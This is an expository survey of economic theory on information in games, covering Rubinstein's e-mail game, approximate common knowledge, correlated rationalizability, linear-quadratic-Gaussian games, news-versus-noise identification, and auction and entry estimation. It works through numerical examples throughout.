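An analyst can never check infinitely many orders of belief, so it would help if agreement on the first hundred were almost as good as agreement on all of them. A game that Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1989, the *e-mail game*, shows that it is not. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, use a version in which two players choose between a and b, with these payoffs for each:

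| | Other chooses a | Other chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| a, good state | 1 | 0 |
| b, good state | 0 | 1 |
| a, bad state | −1 | 0 |
| b, bad state | 0 | 1 |

In the good state, each player wants to match the other. In the bad state, b is always better by 1.

The state is bad with a small probability ε, and only player 1 observes it. If the state is good, her computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability ε, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

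If player 1 sees the bad state, she chooses b. If player 2 has received nothing, either the state is bad, which has probability ε, or the first message got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. He therefore thinks the state is bad with probability 1/(2 − ε), just over one half. Choosing b raises his payoff by 1 in the bad state and lowers it by at most 1 in the good state, so he chooses b.

When player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation, she knows that the state is good, but not whether her message or the confirmation was lost. By the same calculation, it is slightly more likely that her message was lost. In that case player 2 has received nothing and chooses b, so she chooses b too. The same argument applies to each further message, so both players choose b however many messages they have exchanged.

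If ε is 0.001, there is a 90 per cent chance that both players' beliefs match those they would have under common knowledge of the good state, up to at least the hundredth order. Each knows that the state is good, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Yet neither ever chooses a, even though both choosing a would be an equilibrium if the good state were common knowledge.

A single announcement helps players coordinate better than any number of confirmations. Suppose that in the good state an announcement goes to both players at once, and each misses it with probability 0.001, independently of the other. A player who hears it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other has heard it too. There is an equilibrium in which players choose a if they hear the announcement and b if they do not. The beliefs of a player who hears it already differ from common knowledge at the second order, because she can't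 be certain that the other player knows the state, but the difference is small at every order.

### When are two information structures close?

An event is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. If p is close to 1, the event is *approximate common knowledge*. After the announcement, the good state is common p-belief for p = 0.999. In the e-mail game, it is not common p-belief for any p above 1/2. A player 2 who has received no message gives the good state probability at most 1/2, and a player 1 who has received no confirmation thinks player 2 probably got no message. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so common p-belief fails however many messages arrive.

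*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* uses this idea to define when two information structures are close. Under each structure, the players must be very likely to have approximate common knowledge that their hierarchies are near ones that occur under both. This defines the *almost common knowledge topology*, a formal account of which structures are close to one another. The main theorem shows that it is the coarsest topology in which, for every base game, a small enough change in the information structure changes belief-invariant outcomes only slightly. Under any coarser topology, some structures would count as close even though their belief-invariant outcomes differ more than slightly in some game.

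Here "outcomes" include those of approximate equilibria, in which a player may lose a small amount by playing as the equilibrium prescribes. In the e-mail game with the payoffs above, the first player in the chain to switch to a would lose only ε/(2 − ε), so approximate equilibria allow the switch. If a player instead lost 1 by choosing a while the other chose b in the good state, the first to switch would lose more than 1/2 however small ε was, so approximate equilibria would not allow it.

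Closeness in this sense is enough because players under one structure can nearly copy an equilibrium under the other. They do so whenever they have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs are close to those under the other structure. Each of them then thinks it unlikely that anyone is behaving differently, so she loses little by doing the same.

For the other direction, the proof builds a two-part game for any two structures that are not close. Players first report their beliefs up to some finite order, choosing from a finite list, with payments that make accurate reports optimal. They also choose between two actions, as in the e-mail game. A player who reports beliefs that occur under only one of the structures strictly prefers one of these actions, which leads players who think they may be facing her to choose it too, and so on. Under the other structure, no player has such beliefs,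 so this chain does not start.

The topology differs from more familiar notions of convergence only if there are at least two states and two players, the number of signals is unlimited, and the signals are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. The e-mail game meets all these conditions.

### Simple structures are enough for approximation

An information structure is *simple* if each player has finitely many signals and each of her signals leads to a different first-order belief, which is the probability she assigns to each state. Her first-order belief then identifies her whole hierarchy of beliefs. The same paper proves that simple structures are *dense*, meaning that every information structure has simple structures arbitrarily close to it.

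How fine the approximation has to be depends on the structure and the game. Suppose, in the e-mail game with ε = 0.001, we number the players' signals from 0 in the order the argument reached them, and merge all of each player's signals above 100. Both players then receive a merged signal 90 per cent of the time, and in one equilibrium they respond by choosing a, which never happens in the original game. If we merge only the signals above 10,000, both players receive a merged signal less than once in 20,000 times, and the outcome can hardly change. (A further small adjustment makes the first-order beliefs distinct, as the definition requires.) Although every structure has simple structures close to it, no finite list of simple structures comes close to all of them. This is consistent with the sequence of Gensbittel and colleagues in the previous section, whose members all stay a fixed distance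 apart.

Density also matters for the choice between the two treatments of redundant signals. Suppose that in the product example both players see +1 with probability 0.26 and both see −1 with probability 0.24, while each of the two mixed cases keeps probability 0.25. The state is still the product of the signals, and each state still has probability 1/2. But a player who sees +1 now assigns state +1 probability 0.26/0.51, about 0.51, and one who sees −1 assigns it 0.24/0.49, about 0.49. A player's two signals therefore give her different belief hierarchies, so neither signal is redundant and the structure is simple. Players can still earn 1 for certain by choosing a after +1 and b after −1.

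As the two probabilities approach 0.25, these hierarchies approach those of players with no information, and it is common knowledge that they do. With no information, the only Bayes Nash equilibrium is for players to take the safe action. So Bayes Nash outcomes can jump when information changes by an arbitrarily small amount, even if no signal is redundant. Belief-invariant outcomes do not jump in this case, because they include the payoff of 1 even when players have no information.

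The paper shows that this is typical. For any finite structure and any belief-invariant equilibrium, some nearby simple structure has an approximate Bayes Nash equilibrium with almost the same outcome. Tiny differences in first-order beliefs replace the correlating device. The result requires at least two states, because with only one there are no beliefs to adjust. The equilibrium becomes exact if the base game is *rich*, meaning that for every action profile there is some state in which each player strictly prefers her action given the others' actions.

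A designer in a rich game can therefore limit her search to simple structures. This holds for any continuous rule she uses to evaluate a set of possible outcomes, including judging the set by its best or worst case. Another practical advantage of belief-invariant equilibria is that they always exist, whereas some structures with infinitely many signals have no Bayes Nash equilibrium.

### Recording only what matters in one game

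Belief hierarchies are very large because they must apply to every game. Even with two states, a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1, a second-order belief is a distribution over the states and such numbers, and each further level is more complicated. An analyst who studies one game with finitely many actions often needs much less than the full hierarchy.

A recommended action was enough to represent equilibrium play in one game. Gossner and Veiel show that, for correlated rationalizability, the set of actions that survive all rounds of deletion is not enough. In the e-mail game, only b survives at every signal. If we replaced each signal with the message "only b survives", every player would always receive the same message and learn nothing from it. Players would then assign probability ε to the bad state, and both a and b would survive.

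The replacement works if each player learns her *record*, the whole sequence of her surviving sets, round by round. In the e-mail game, player 1's record in the bad state is "only b from the first round on". Player 2 has the same record if he has received nothing, because he thinks the bad state is more likely. If player 1 has sent one message and received no confirmation, her record is "both actions after the first round, then only b". Each further step up the chain delays the deletion by one round. If the players receive these records as signals and we run the deletion again, we get the same records. Only countably many records are possible, because a player with k actions can lose actions in at most k − 1 rounds.

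This method works if merging signals with the same record does not change the record. Gossner and Veiel prove that merging them never changes the record in games where each player has two actions, or in games with ordered actions where each further increase in a player's action brings a smaller gain and the gain from a higher action is larger when the other players choose higher actions.

It can fail otherwise. Suppose action a gives 1 unless the opponent chooses z, action b gives 1 unless he chooses y, and both give 0 in those exceptions. Action c always gives 2/3. A player who knows that her opponent will choose x or y rules out c, since a always gives 1. She keeps b as well as a, because b also gives 1 if he chooses x. If she knows instead that he will choose x or z, she again keeps only a and b. But if she doesn't know which case she is in, she may think the two equally likely and expect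 y in the first and z in the second. Then a and b each have an expected payoff of 1/2, so c survives as well.

For games of this kind, the paper adds a tag to the record each time the surviving set changes. The tag shows which part of a finite partition the player's belief was in, and the partition is chosen so that any average of beliefs in the same part is also in that part. The tagged records are still countable, and they reproduce the original records exactly, including their joint distribution with the state.

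An analyst can check whether a distribution over states and tagged records could come from some information structure by testing at most 2k conditions for each record of a player with k actions. Each set in the record must be the right one when it first appears and just before it changes. The last set never changes, so its second condition is that its actions remain best replies to the sets that the other players end up with. The rounds in between need no check because surviving sets can only shrink. In the e-mail game, four conditions are enough for any signal, however long the chain behind it.

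Not every sequence of surviving sets can occur in a given game. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026), which does not assume a common prior, shows that for any finite game, a finite diagram generates all the possible sequences, with arrows showing which sets may follow which. For the payoffs above, the diagram has only two positions, "both actions" and "only b". "Both actions" can lead to itself or to "only b", and "only b" leads only to itself.

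In a variation, the bad state makes b the dominant action for player 1 and a the dominant action for player 2. Player 1 can then be reduced to b only in odd rounds and to a only in even rounds, and the opposite holds for player 2, because each deletion by one player can only trigger a deletion by the other in the next round. The smallest description of information for this game must track whether the round is odd or even, which is unnecessary in the other game.

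These records are exact for correlated rationalizability, which identifies the actions a player might take but not how often she takes them. Bayes Nash equilibrium and the stricter forms of correlated equilibrium depend on possibilities for correlation that surviving sets do not capture, and these concepts have no comparable round-by-round procedure. It is an open question whether finitely many additional details at each round would be enough for independent rationalizability.

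## How much can be recovered in games with quadratic payoffs and normal signals?

In *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* games, a widely used class, payoffs are quadratic in the actions and the state, and the state and all signals have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Averages, variances and covariances are enough to describe play in these games, and explicit formulas show what an observer can learn about the players' information. By contrast, a complete description of players' beliefs can be complicated even for one finite game. Roy Radner studied problems of this kind for teams in 1962, and economists now use linear-quadratic-Gaussian games to model markets with uncertain demand and investors who try to guess what others will do.

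### Linear best responses

Miyashita's market from the first section belongs to this class. It has a very large number of firms, each too small to affect total output Y. A firm that produces x units earns (1 − τ)(θ − Y)x − x²/2, but it doesn't know θ or Y when it chooses x. Its expected profit is highest when

xᵢ = (1 − τ) Eᵢ[θ − Y],

where Eᵢ is the expectation given firm i's signals. The general form of such a best response is

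xᵢ = r Eᵢ[Y] + b Eᵢ[θ] + c.

The number r measures how players respond to one another. If r is negative, as in the market, where r = −(1 − τ), a player does less when she expects others to do more, and economists call the actions *strategic substitutes*. If r is positive, the actions are *strategic complements*. If r is zero, each player only has to forecast θ. Bergemann and Morris give all players the same r, b and c. Miyashita lets these vary between players, along with how strongly each player influences each of the others, so his version also covers networks.

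When signals and the state are jointly normal, the expectation of one given another is linear. So if all other players respond linearly to their signals, a player's best response is also linear. Miyashita proves that almost every game in the class has exactly one equilibrium in linear strategies, and that this equilibrium changes continuously with payoffs and information. In the market it is the only equilibrium of any kind. An information structure like B, which had nine equilibria in the investment game, can't occur here.

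As an example, suppose there is no tax and θ has mean 0 and variance 1. Demand and output are then deviations from their averages, so they can be negative. Each firm sees a private signal S₁ = θ + η₁ and a public signal S₂ = θ + η₂. The noises are independent with variance 1. Each firm has its own η₁, but η₂ is the same for all. A firm's best estimate of θ is (S₁ + S₂)/3.

Suppose every firm produces φ₁S₁ + φ₂S₂. The private noises cancel out across firms, so Y = φ₁θ + φ₂S₂, and the best response of a single firm is

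(1 − φ₁)(S₁ + S₂)/3 − φ₂S₂.

In equilibrium this must equal φ₁S₁ + φ₂S₂. Matching the coefficients gives φ₁ = (1 − φ₁)/3 and φ₂ = (1 − φ₁)/3 − φ₂, so φ₁ = 1/4 and φ₂ = 1/8. The two signals are equally accurate, but firms give the public one half as much weight because when it is high, all their rivals also produce more, which lowers the price.

### The moment conditions

Each firm's output in the example is (3θ + 2η₁ + η₂)/8. Its variance is 14/64, its covariance with θ is 24/64, and its covariance with another firm's output is 10/64. The first number is the second minus the third, and this is true under any information. To see why, multiply both sides of xᵢ = Eᵢ[θ − Y] by xᵢ, which the firm knows, and average over all signals. With outputs averaging zero, this gives

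Var(xᵢ) = Cov(xᵢ, θ) − Cov(xᵢ, Y).

For general payoffs the condition is Var(xᵢ) = r Cov(xᵢ, Y) + b Cov(xᵢ, θ). The average action must also equal (bμ + c)/(1 − r) when θ has mean μ, so average output gives no information about what firms know.

These conditions are the obedience test for this class of games. A firm that knows only its recommended output expects θ − Y to rise with that output at the rate Cov(xᵢ, θ − Y)/Var(xᵢ). It obeys every recommendation if this rate is 1, which is the variance condition. Bergemann and Morris show that a normally distributed outcome in which all players are alike can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets the two conditions and two restrictions on correlations. Actions must move with the state in the direction that b implies. The correlation between two players' actions must also be at least the square of the correlation between one player's action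 and the state, because following the same θ makes their actions correlated at least that much. If the outcome isn't normal, the conditions on averages and variances still hold, but they no longer describe it completely.

The same algebra shows that a firm's expected profit is half the average of its squared output, which is 7/64 in the example. An observer with data on output can therefore calculate profits under the current tax without knowing anything about the firms' signals.

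### One signal per player

Miyashita's main device is the *canonical* information structure, in which each player sees a single number

S*ᵢ = hᵢθ + εᵢ

with a variance of 1. The *exposure* hᵢ, which is never negative, measures how strongly the signal depends on the state. The noise εᵢ is independent of the state, but different players' noises may be correlated. The exposures and the covariances of the noises describe the structure completely.

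Canonical structures can reproduce any normal outcome that meets the moment conditions. The construction takes a player's action, subtracts its mean, divides it by its standard deviation, and reverses the sign if the action moves against the state. The result is a recommended action in different units. In the example, the standard deviation of output is √14/8, so the canonical signal is

S* = (3θ + 2η₁ + η₂)/√14.

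S* has exposure 3/√14, or about 0.80. Its noise has variance (4 + 1)/14 = 5/14, and the noises of two firms have covariance 1/14. (Miyashita's June 2026 text gives the noise variance as the square of a sum, which would be 9/14 here and would make the signal's variance greater than 1.) Firms that see only S* produce √14/8 times its value, and the outcome is the same as before. So an observer who knows the payoffs and the full joint distribution of outputs and demand still can't tell whether firms have two signals or one.

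Bergemann and Morris use a different family of simple structures, with one private and one public signal as in the example. For given payoffs, this family also reproduces every symmetric outcome, with exactly one pair of accuracies for each outcome. In the example, it recovers the true signals. Each family therefore gives the observer exactly one answer, but the answers differ. The answer is unique only because the observer considers a single family, and the data cannot justify that choice.

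### Recovering the canonical signal from two states

Within the canonical family, an observer can calculate every parameter from the distribution of actions in two different states, provided she knows the prior variance of θ, written σ². She needs two statistics. The first is the slope β of the average action as the state changes:

βᵢ = (average action at θ₁ − average action at θ₂)/(θ₁ − θ₂).

The other is the covariance γᵢⱼ between the actions of players i and j when the state stays the same, which for i = j is the variance of one player's action. Then

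hᵢ = |βᵢ| / √(σ²βᵢ² + γᵢᵢ) and Var(εᵢ) = γᵢᵢ / (σ²βᵢ² + γᵢᵢ).

The square root in the first formula is the strength of the player's response to her signal. Dividing γᵢⱼ by both players' response strengths gives the covariance of their noises.

In the example, average output is 3/8 when θ = 1 and −3/8 when θ = −1, so β = 3/8. For a fixed θ, output has variance 5/64, and two firms' outputs have covariance 1/64. The formula for h gives (3/8)/√(9/64 + 5/64) = 3/√14, which is the correct value.

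Two states are enough because the average action is a linear function of θ and the covariances are the same in every state. With data on a third state, an observer could test the model by checking whether the three averages lie on a line. The observer doesn't need to know the payoffs, because the formulas use only the actions and the difference between the states. The formulas require every player's average action to change with the state. If a player's action varies but its average is the same in every state, her signal has zero exposure. Reversing the signs of both her signal and her response to it would then leave the distribution of actions unchanged, so the observer learns the size of her noise covariances but not their sign.

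Miyashita suggests that an observer could group firms by region or industry and treat the firms in a group as independent draws given the state, but this works only if firms have no noise in common. In the example, η₂ is the same for all firms in a given year. Suppose it happens to be 1 in a year when θ = 1, and −1 in a year when θ = −1. Average output in those years is then 1/2 and −1/2, so the slope appears to be 1/2 instead of 3/8, and the variance across firms is only 1/16. The formulas then give an h² of 0.8 instead of 9/14. The observer needs many years with the same level of demand for the public noise to average out.

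### How interaction hides information

We can measure how much a player knows by the share of the state's variance that her signals remove. For normal signals, this share gives the same ranking as Blackwell's order. The canonical signal removes a share h², which is 9/14 ≈ 0.643 in the example. The two true signals remove 2/3 ≈ 0.667, since they reduce the variance of θ from 1 to 1/3.

Miyashita proves that the share for the canonical signal is a lower bound for every structure that fits the data, whatever the payoffs. As in finite games, a player must know at least her recommended action. This also puts a lower bound on how well she can predict other players' actions. In the example, each firm's signal must explain at least 25/49 ≈ 0.51 of the variance of a rival's output. The true signals explain 13/21 ≈ 0.62.

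The lower bound is exact when players don't interact, because a player's action then reveals her best estimate of θ. With interaction, her action combines an estimate of θ with an estimate of what others will do, and the observer sees only the combination. If the private and public signals are equally accurate, players give the public signal 1/(1 − r) times the weight of the private one. If r = 3/4, the public signal gets four times the weight, and actions remove only 25/42 ≈ 0.595 of the state's variance for an observer, while the players' signals remove 2/3.

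The gap between what a player knows and what her actions reveal can be much larger. If a player knows θ exactly but cares only about matching others who follow a vague public report, she will follow it too. Her actions then show only that she has read the report.

If the observer knows the payoffs, she can also find an upper bound on the share of θ's variance that a firm's signals remove. A firm's error, θ − Y − xᵢ, must be unrelated to everything the firm knows, since the firm would otherwise adjust its output. In the example the error is (θ − η₁ − η₂)/4, which has variance 3/16 and covariance 1/4 with θ. The part of θ that moves with the error therefore has variance (1/4)²/(3/16) = 1/3, and the firm can't know it. Its signals remove at most 2/3 of the variance, which is the share the true signals remove. The data and the payoffs therefore imply that the share is between 0.643 and 0.667.

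An observer who doesn't know the payoffs cannot tell whether actions are substitutes or complements. Bergemann and Morris prove that if the players can have any information, every value of r below 1 fits every symmetric outcome in which actions respond to the state. Each row of the table below gives the same outcome as the example. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its noise.

| r | b | Precision of private signal | Precision of public signal | Share of state's variance removed |
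|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.583 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.643 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 1.78 | 0.11 | 0.654 |

Partial knowledge of the signals can be enough to determine the sign of r. If the observer knows that firms have a public signal with a precision above 0.36, she can conclude that r is negative. If she knows that their private signals have a precision above 1.44, she can conclude that r is positive. With complete knowledge of the signals, she can calculate r, b and c exactly.

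### A tax of one half

The true signals and the canonical signal stop being equivalent when the government introduces a tax. With τ = 1/2, firms respond half as strongly to θ − Y, so r rises from −1 to −1/2. Under the true signals, the equations for the weights become φ₁ = (1 − φ₁)/6 and φ₂ = (1 − φ₁)/6 − φ₂/2, which give an output of S₁/7 + 2S₂/21. Firms now put two-thirds as much weight on the public signal as on the private one, up from half, because their rivals' output matters less to them.

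A firm with only the canonical signal can change how strongly it responds to that signal, but it can't shift weight from one signal to another. Two firms' signals have a correlation of 9/14 + 1/14 = 5/7, so the response φ must satisfy φ = (h − 5φ/7)/2, which gives φ = 7h/19.

| | True signals | Canonical signal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of output, no tax | 0.2188 | 0.2188 |
| Variance of output, tax of 1/2 | 0.0862 | 0.0873 |
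| Correlation between two firms' outputs, no tax | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Correlation between two firms' outputs, tax of 1/2 | 0.763 | 0.714 |

Expected revenue is τ/(1 − τ) times the variance of output, which makes the two equal at this tax rate. A tax authority that assumed the canonical signal was the firms' actual information would overestimate its revenue by about 1.3 per cent. The error is small because the data already restrict the firms' information to a narrow range.

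The correlation between firms' outputs is a better way to detect the difference. If every firm has a single canonical signal with the same exposure, a tax rescales all outputs but doesn't change the correlation between them. If an authority finds that this correlation has changed, firms must have more than one signal, or their information must have changed along with the tax.

### A guaranteed minimum

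The authority can also use its data without pretending that the canonical signal is the true one. It knows that each firm's signals remove at least a share R of the state's variance, where R is 9/14 in the example. For a given R, output varies least when all firms have the same information, because each then knows exactly what its rivals will do and holds back accordingly. If all firms saw the same report, each would produce (1 − τ)/(2 − τ) times its estimate of θ. Miyashita proves that no information structure with at least this much information produces a lower average variance, so

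average variance of output ≥ ((1 − τ)/(2 − τ))² R.

At a tax of 1/2, the minimum is 1/14 ≈ 0.071, compared with a true value of 0.086. The minimum for revenue is the same number. Producer surplus, the firms' total expected profit, is half the variance, so its minimum is 0.036 and its true value is 0.043. (The June 2026 text leaves out the half in its guarantee for producer surplus, which would put the minimum above the true value.)

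The revenue guarantee is τ(1 − τ)/(2 − τ)² times R, so a tax of 2/3 maximizes it for any value of R. An authority that wants the highest guarantee should choose this tax however much firms know. The data only determine how much revenue it is guaranteed.

When actions are complements, players who expect others to respond to the state respond more strongly themselves, so information that players have in common increases the variance of actions. The minimum variance is then the variance that would result if each player responded only to her own estimate of the state and ignored everyone else.

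### Uncertainty without noise

Players can be uncertain even if their signals contain no noise, unlike the firms in the market, whose uncertainty about demand came entirely from noise. In *Information and volatility*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2015) study an economy in which each agent faces her own shock and an aggregate shock. Pavan and Vives (2015) trace this model to work by Vives on information sharing among firms. Bergemann and colleagues find that aggregate output is most volatile when agents observe a combination of the two shocks without noise but cannot separate them.

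Suppose firms don't interact, and each wants its output to match θ + νᵢ, where θ has variance 1 and the firm's own shock νᵢ has variance 3. If firms knew both shocks, total output would equal θ and have variance 1. If instead each firm sees only the noise-free signal 3θ + νᵢ, the signal has variance 12 and covariance 6 with θ + νᵢ, so the firm's best estimate is half the signal, or 1.5θ + 0.5νᵢ. The firms' own shocks cancel out in the total, which is 1.5θ and has variance 2.25. Firms overreact to the aggregate shock because they mistake part of it for their own. No other information makes total output more volatile in this example. If the firms' own shocks had variance 8, the highest possible variance of total output would be 4.

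An observer who records only θ and output would treat νᵢ as noise. She would still correctly estimate what firms know about θ, since observing either output or the signal reduces the variance of θ by 3/4. But she would misjudge the payoffs, because the data would look as if each firm wanted to produce twice its estimate of θ. In fact, firms respond to θ one for one but can't tell it apart from their own shocks.

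### News or noise in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists face a similar problem when they ask how much of the business cycle comes from changes in people's beliefs about the future. A *news* model assumes that people learn part of a future change, such as a rise in productivity, with certainty. A *noise* model assumes that they receive an imperfect signal about the whole change. Chahrour and Jurado (2018), in *News or Noise?*, prove that the two kinds of model are observationally equivalent.

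The working-paper version, Chahrour and Jurado (2016), illustrates this with a variable that is independent from one period to the next. In the news model, its value next period is n + u, where people already know n and u will be a surprise. In the noise model, they see next period's value plus an independent error v. The two models fit the same data if the variable has the same variance in both, and if

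Var(v)/Var(variable) = Var(u)/Var(n).

For example, let n and u each have variance 1/2. In the equivalent noise model, the variable and the error in the signal each have variance 1, so people's best forecast of the variable is half the signal. The forecast and the forecast error are independent and each have variance 1/2, just like n and u.

This equivalence is stronger than the one between the true and canonical signals in the market, because it holds even when the observer sees people's beliefs as well as the variable itself. In many macroeconomic models, people's behaviour depends only on the current and past values of such variables and on beliefs about their future. The news and noise versions of such a model therefore imply the same behaviour, even after a change in policy, whereas the tax made it possible to tell the two structures in the market apart.

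The two models do explain fluctuations by different causes. In the example, if v rises by 1, the forecast rises by 1/2 and people are disappointed by 1/2 in the next period. In the news model, the same events appear as good news of 1/2 followed by a bad surprise that cancels it. A change in n always shows up later in the variable, so a researcher who adds up the effects of n mixes changes in beliefs with changes in fundamentals. The noise model separates them, and half of the variance of forecasts in the example comes from v.

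Each news model has many equivalent noise models, with different signals, but the share of fluctuations due to noise is the same in all of them. Chahrour and Jurado calculated this share for three published models of the US economy, using the original estimates. In one, by Barsky and Sims, noise accounts for 9 per cent of fluctuations in consumption, where the original study reported 1 per cent. In another, by Blanchard, L'Huillier and Lorenzoni, the share is 57 per cent, where the original study reported 44 per cent. For investment, it is at most 11 per cent in all three models.

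The equivalence depends on which variables the observer sees. Benati, Eisenstat and Koop (2018), in *Can News and Noise Shocks Be Disentangled?*, show that it fails if the observer has data on both the noisy signal and the variable it is about.

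## How do empirical studies deal with information they cannot see?

An economist who estimates a game usually knows neither the players' information nor their payoffs. She may want to learn what an oil tract is worth to a bidder, or how much a shop loses when a rival opens nearby. Different payoffs can lead to the same actions when they are paired with different information. Earlier sections compared information structures in a fixed base game, but in applied work, models that differ in both payoffs and information are often observationally equivalent.

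### The same bids from two kinds of auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Under *private values*, each bidder knows what the object is worth to her. Under *common values*, other bidders have information that would change her estimate, as when several oil companies have each surveyed part of the same field. Winning is then bad news about the object's value because the others were less optimistic, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

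Laffont and Vuong (1996), in *Structural Analysis of Auction Data*, showed that bids alone can't distinguish the two cases if the number of bidders is always the same. Their result is for *affiliated* values, where, roughly, a high signal for one bidder makes high signals and values more likely for the rest. *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions* states the general result that every model with affiliated values is observationally equivalent to one with affiliated private values.

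The reason lies in how a bidder chooses her bid b. If she raises it slightly, she pays more whenever she would have won anyway. This has probability G(b | b), the chance that the highest rival bid is at most b when she bids b. She also wins some auctions in which the highest rival bid was just above b, and these have probability density g(b | b). In them she gains ζ − b, where ζ is what the object is worth to her on average when her strongest rival has the same signal as she does. At the best bid the two effects balance, so

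ζ = b + G(b | b)/g(b | b).

An analyst who has all the bids can calculate the right-hand side. Athey and Haile (2001), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, use this condition for both private-values and common-values auctions. Under private values, ζ is the bidder's value, while under common values it also depends on what her rivals know. If each bidder in any common-values auction instead had a private value equal to her ζ, the condition for the best bid and the bids themselves would be the same.

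For example, suppose two bidders have independent signals x₁ and x₂, uniform between 0 and 1, and a tract is worth x₁ + x₂ to either of them. If the rival bids her signal, a bidder with signal x who bids b earns xb − b²/2 on average, which is highest at b = x, so in equilibrium both bid their signals. Suppose instead that the tract is worth 2x₁ to bidder 1 and 2x₂ to bidder 2, and each knows her own value. If the rival again bids her signal, a bidder with value v earns (v − b)b on average and bids v/2, which is her signal. In both cases the bids are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the analyst calculates ζ = 2b.

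The two models agree on every bid but disagree about profits and about the effect of a reserve price, the lowest bid that the seller accepts:

| | Private values | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average profit, no reserve | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Seller's revenue, no reserve | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Seller's revenue, reserve of 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.720 |
| Seller's revenue, reserve of 1 | 0.833 | 0.617 |

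A reserve of 1 is the best choice under private values, but under a common value it leaves the seller worse off than no reserve at all. With private values, a bidder takes part if her signal is at least 1/2. With a common value, she needs a signal of at least 2/3, because she wins only if the other bidder's signal is low.

Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2002), in *Structural Estimation of the Affiliated Private Value Auction Model*, show that the private-values model can be recovered completely from the bids, and they derive what it rules out. An analyst who assumes private values therefore gets a single answer, like the observer in the previous section who considered only canonical signals. The data may contradict that answer, for example if the calculated ζ falls as the bid rises, but they can't show that a common-values model would have been better.

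### Data that break the tie

One way to separate the models is to compare bids when the number of bidders changes. Suppose there are three potential bidders with independent signals, uniform on [0, 1], and the tract is worth x₁ + x₂ + x₃ even if one of them stays away. The seller uses a *second-price* auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder then bids the average value of the tract if her strongest rival has the same signal as she has. With two bidders present, a bidder with signal x bids 2x + 1/2, since the absent bidder's signal averages 1/2. With three, she bids 2x + x/2, because the third signal must then lie below x. She therefore bids less when there are more bidders.

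The average price nevertheless rises from 1.17 with two bidders to 1.25 with three, because the second-highest of three signals tends to be higher than the lower of two. Athey and Haile correct for this by imagining that one bidder drops out of the three-bidder auction at random. A third of the time she is the lowest bidder, and the lower of the two remaining bids is the one that used to be in the middle. Otherwise the lowest bid is still there. Under private values, an extra rival does not change anyone's bid in a second-price auction, so the average price with two bidders should equal

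2/3 × average lowest bid of three + 1/3 × average middle bid of three.

In the example this is 2/3 × 0.625 + 1/3 × 1.25 = 0.83, far below the actual 1.17, so an analyst with enough data would reject private values. The same test works in ascending auctions, whichever symmetric equilibrium the bidders play. The number of bidders must vary for reasons unrelated to values, so the test fails if better tracts attract more bidders.

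In first-price auctions, bids can rise or fall with competition whether values are private or common. Haile, Hong and Shum based their test on the winner's curse, which grows with the number of rivals. Under private values, the distribution of ζ should not change with the number of bidders.

Data on what the object turned out to be worth can also help. In the two-bidder example, if the bids were 0.6 and 0.2, the tract is worth 0.8 under a common value and 1.2 to the winner under private values. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter had such data for offshore oil leases, where production eventually reveals the value, and used them to measure the winner's curse. Few markets keep such records.

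Missing bids make information even harder to infer. An ascending auction ends when the second-last bidder drops out, so nobody sees how high the winner would have gone. Athey and Haile give two models with three bidders and the same uniform signals. In the first, the object is worth the average of the signals. In the second, it is worth a third of the lowest signal plus a sixth of the middle one and half of the highest. If the signals are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the object is worth 0.6 in the first model and 0.65 in the second, but the price is 0.5 in both. This is because the last two bidders decide when to drop out by assuming that their signals are equal, and the two formulas give the same value whenever the top two signals are equal. The best reserve price differs between the models, even though the bidders have the same signals in both.

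### Which values fit the bids under any information?

An analyst can find every distribution of values that fits the bids under some information structure, instead of assuming private or common values. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, by Vasilis Syrgkanis, Elie Tamer and Juba Ziani, does this with Bayes correlated equilibrium. For each candidate distribution, the linear programme described earlier checks whether some information structure could have produced the observed bids.

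Simple arguments give a rough version of the result. Suppose that an analyst has the bids from the first example, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. She knows that the tract is worth the same to both bidders, but nothing about their information. Nobody bids at an average loss, since bidding 0 is always possible, so the average value m is at least the average winning bid, 2/3. A bidder could also bid 1 every time, win every auction and earn m − 1. The two bidders together earn m − 2/3, so one of them earns at most half of that. Since she does not switch to bidding 1,

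m − 1 ≤ (m − 2/3)/2,

and hence m is at most 4/3. With independent signals that add up to the value, the analyst would have concluded that m is exactly 1. Without them, she can say only that it is between 2/3 and 4/3.

Both limits are possible. It is still an equilibrium for both bidders to bid their signals if the tract is worth twice the lower signal, which makes the average value 2/3, or twice the higher signal, which makes it 4/3. The exact answer of 1 therefore comes from the assumption that the value is the sum of the signals, not from the bids.

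### Supermarkets and shopping malls

In studies of market entry, the payoffs are the main unknown. Magnolfi and Roncoroni start with a small example in which each of two firms gets a shock ε, uniform between −1 and 1. A firm earns ε if it enters alone, ε − 1/2 if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. The analyst wants to estimate the loss of 1/2 from competition.

If each firm sees both shocks, both enter only when both shocks exceed 1/2, which happens with probability 1/16. If each sees only its own shock, a firm enters when that shock exceeds 1/5, and both enter with probability 4/25. Firms enter together more often in the second case because neither knows that the other is entering.

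Suppose that the firms see only their own shocks, but the analyst assumes that they see both. She then needs a loss from competition of only 0.2 to explain why both enter 16 per cent of the time. If instead the firms see both shocks and she assumes that they see only their own, she needs a loss of 2. In this example she could discover the first mistake because her model predicts that 25 per cent of markets have no entrants, whereas the figure in the data is 36 per cent. A realistic model has more parameters, which can adjust to fit the data and hide such a mismatch.

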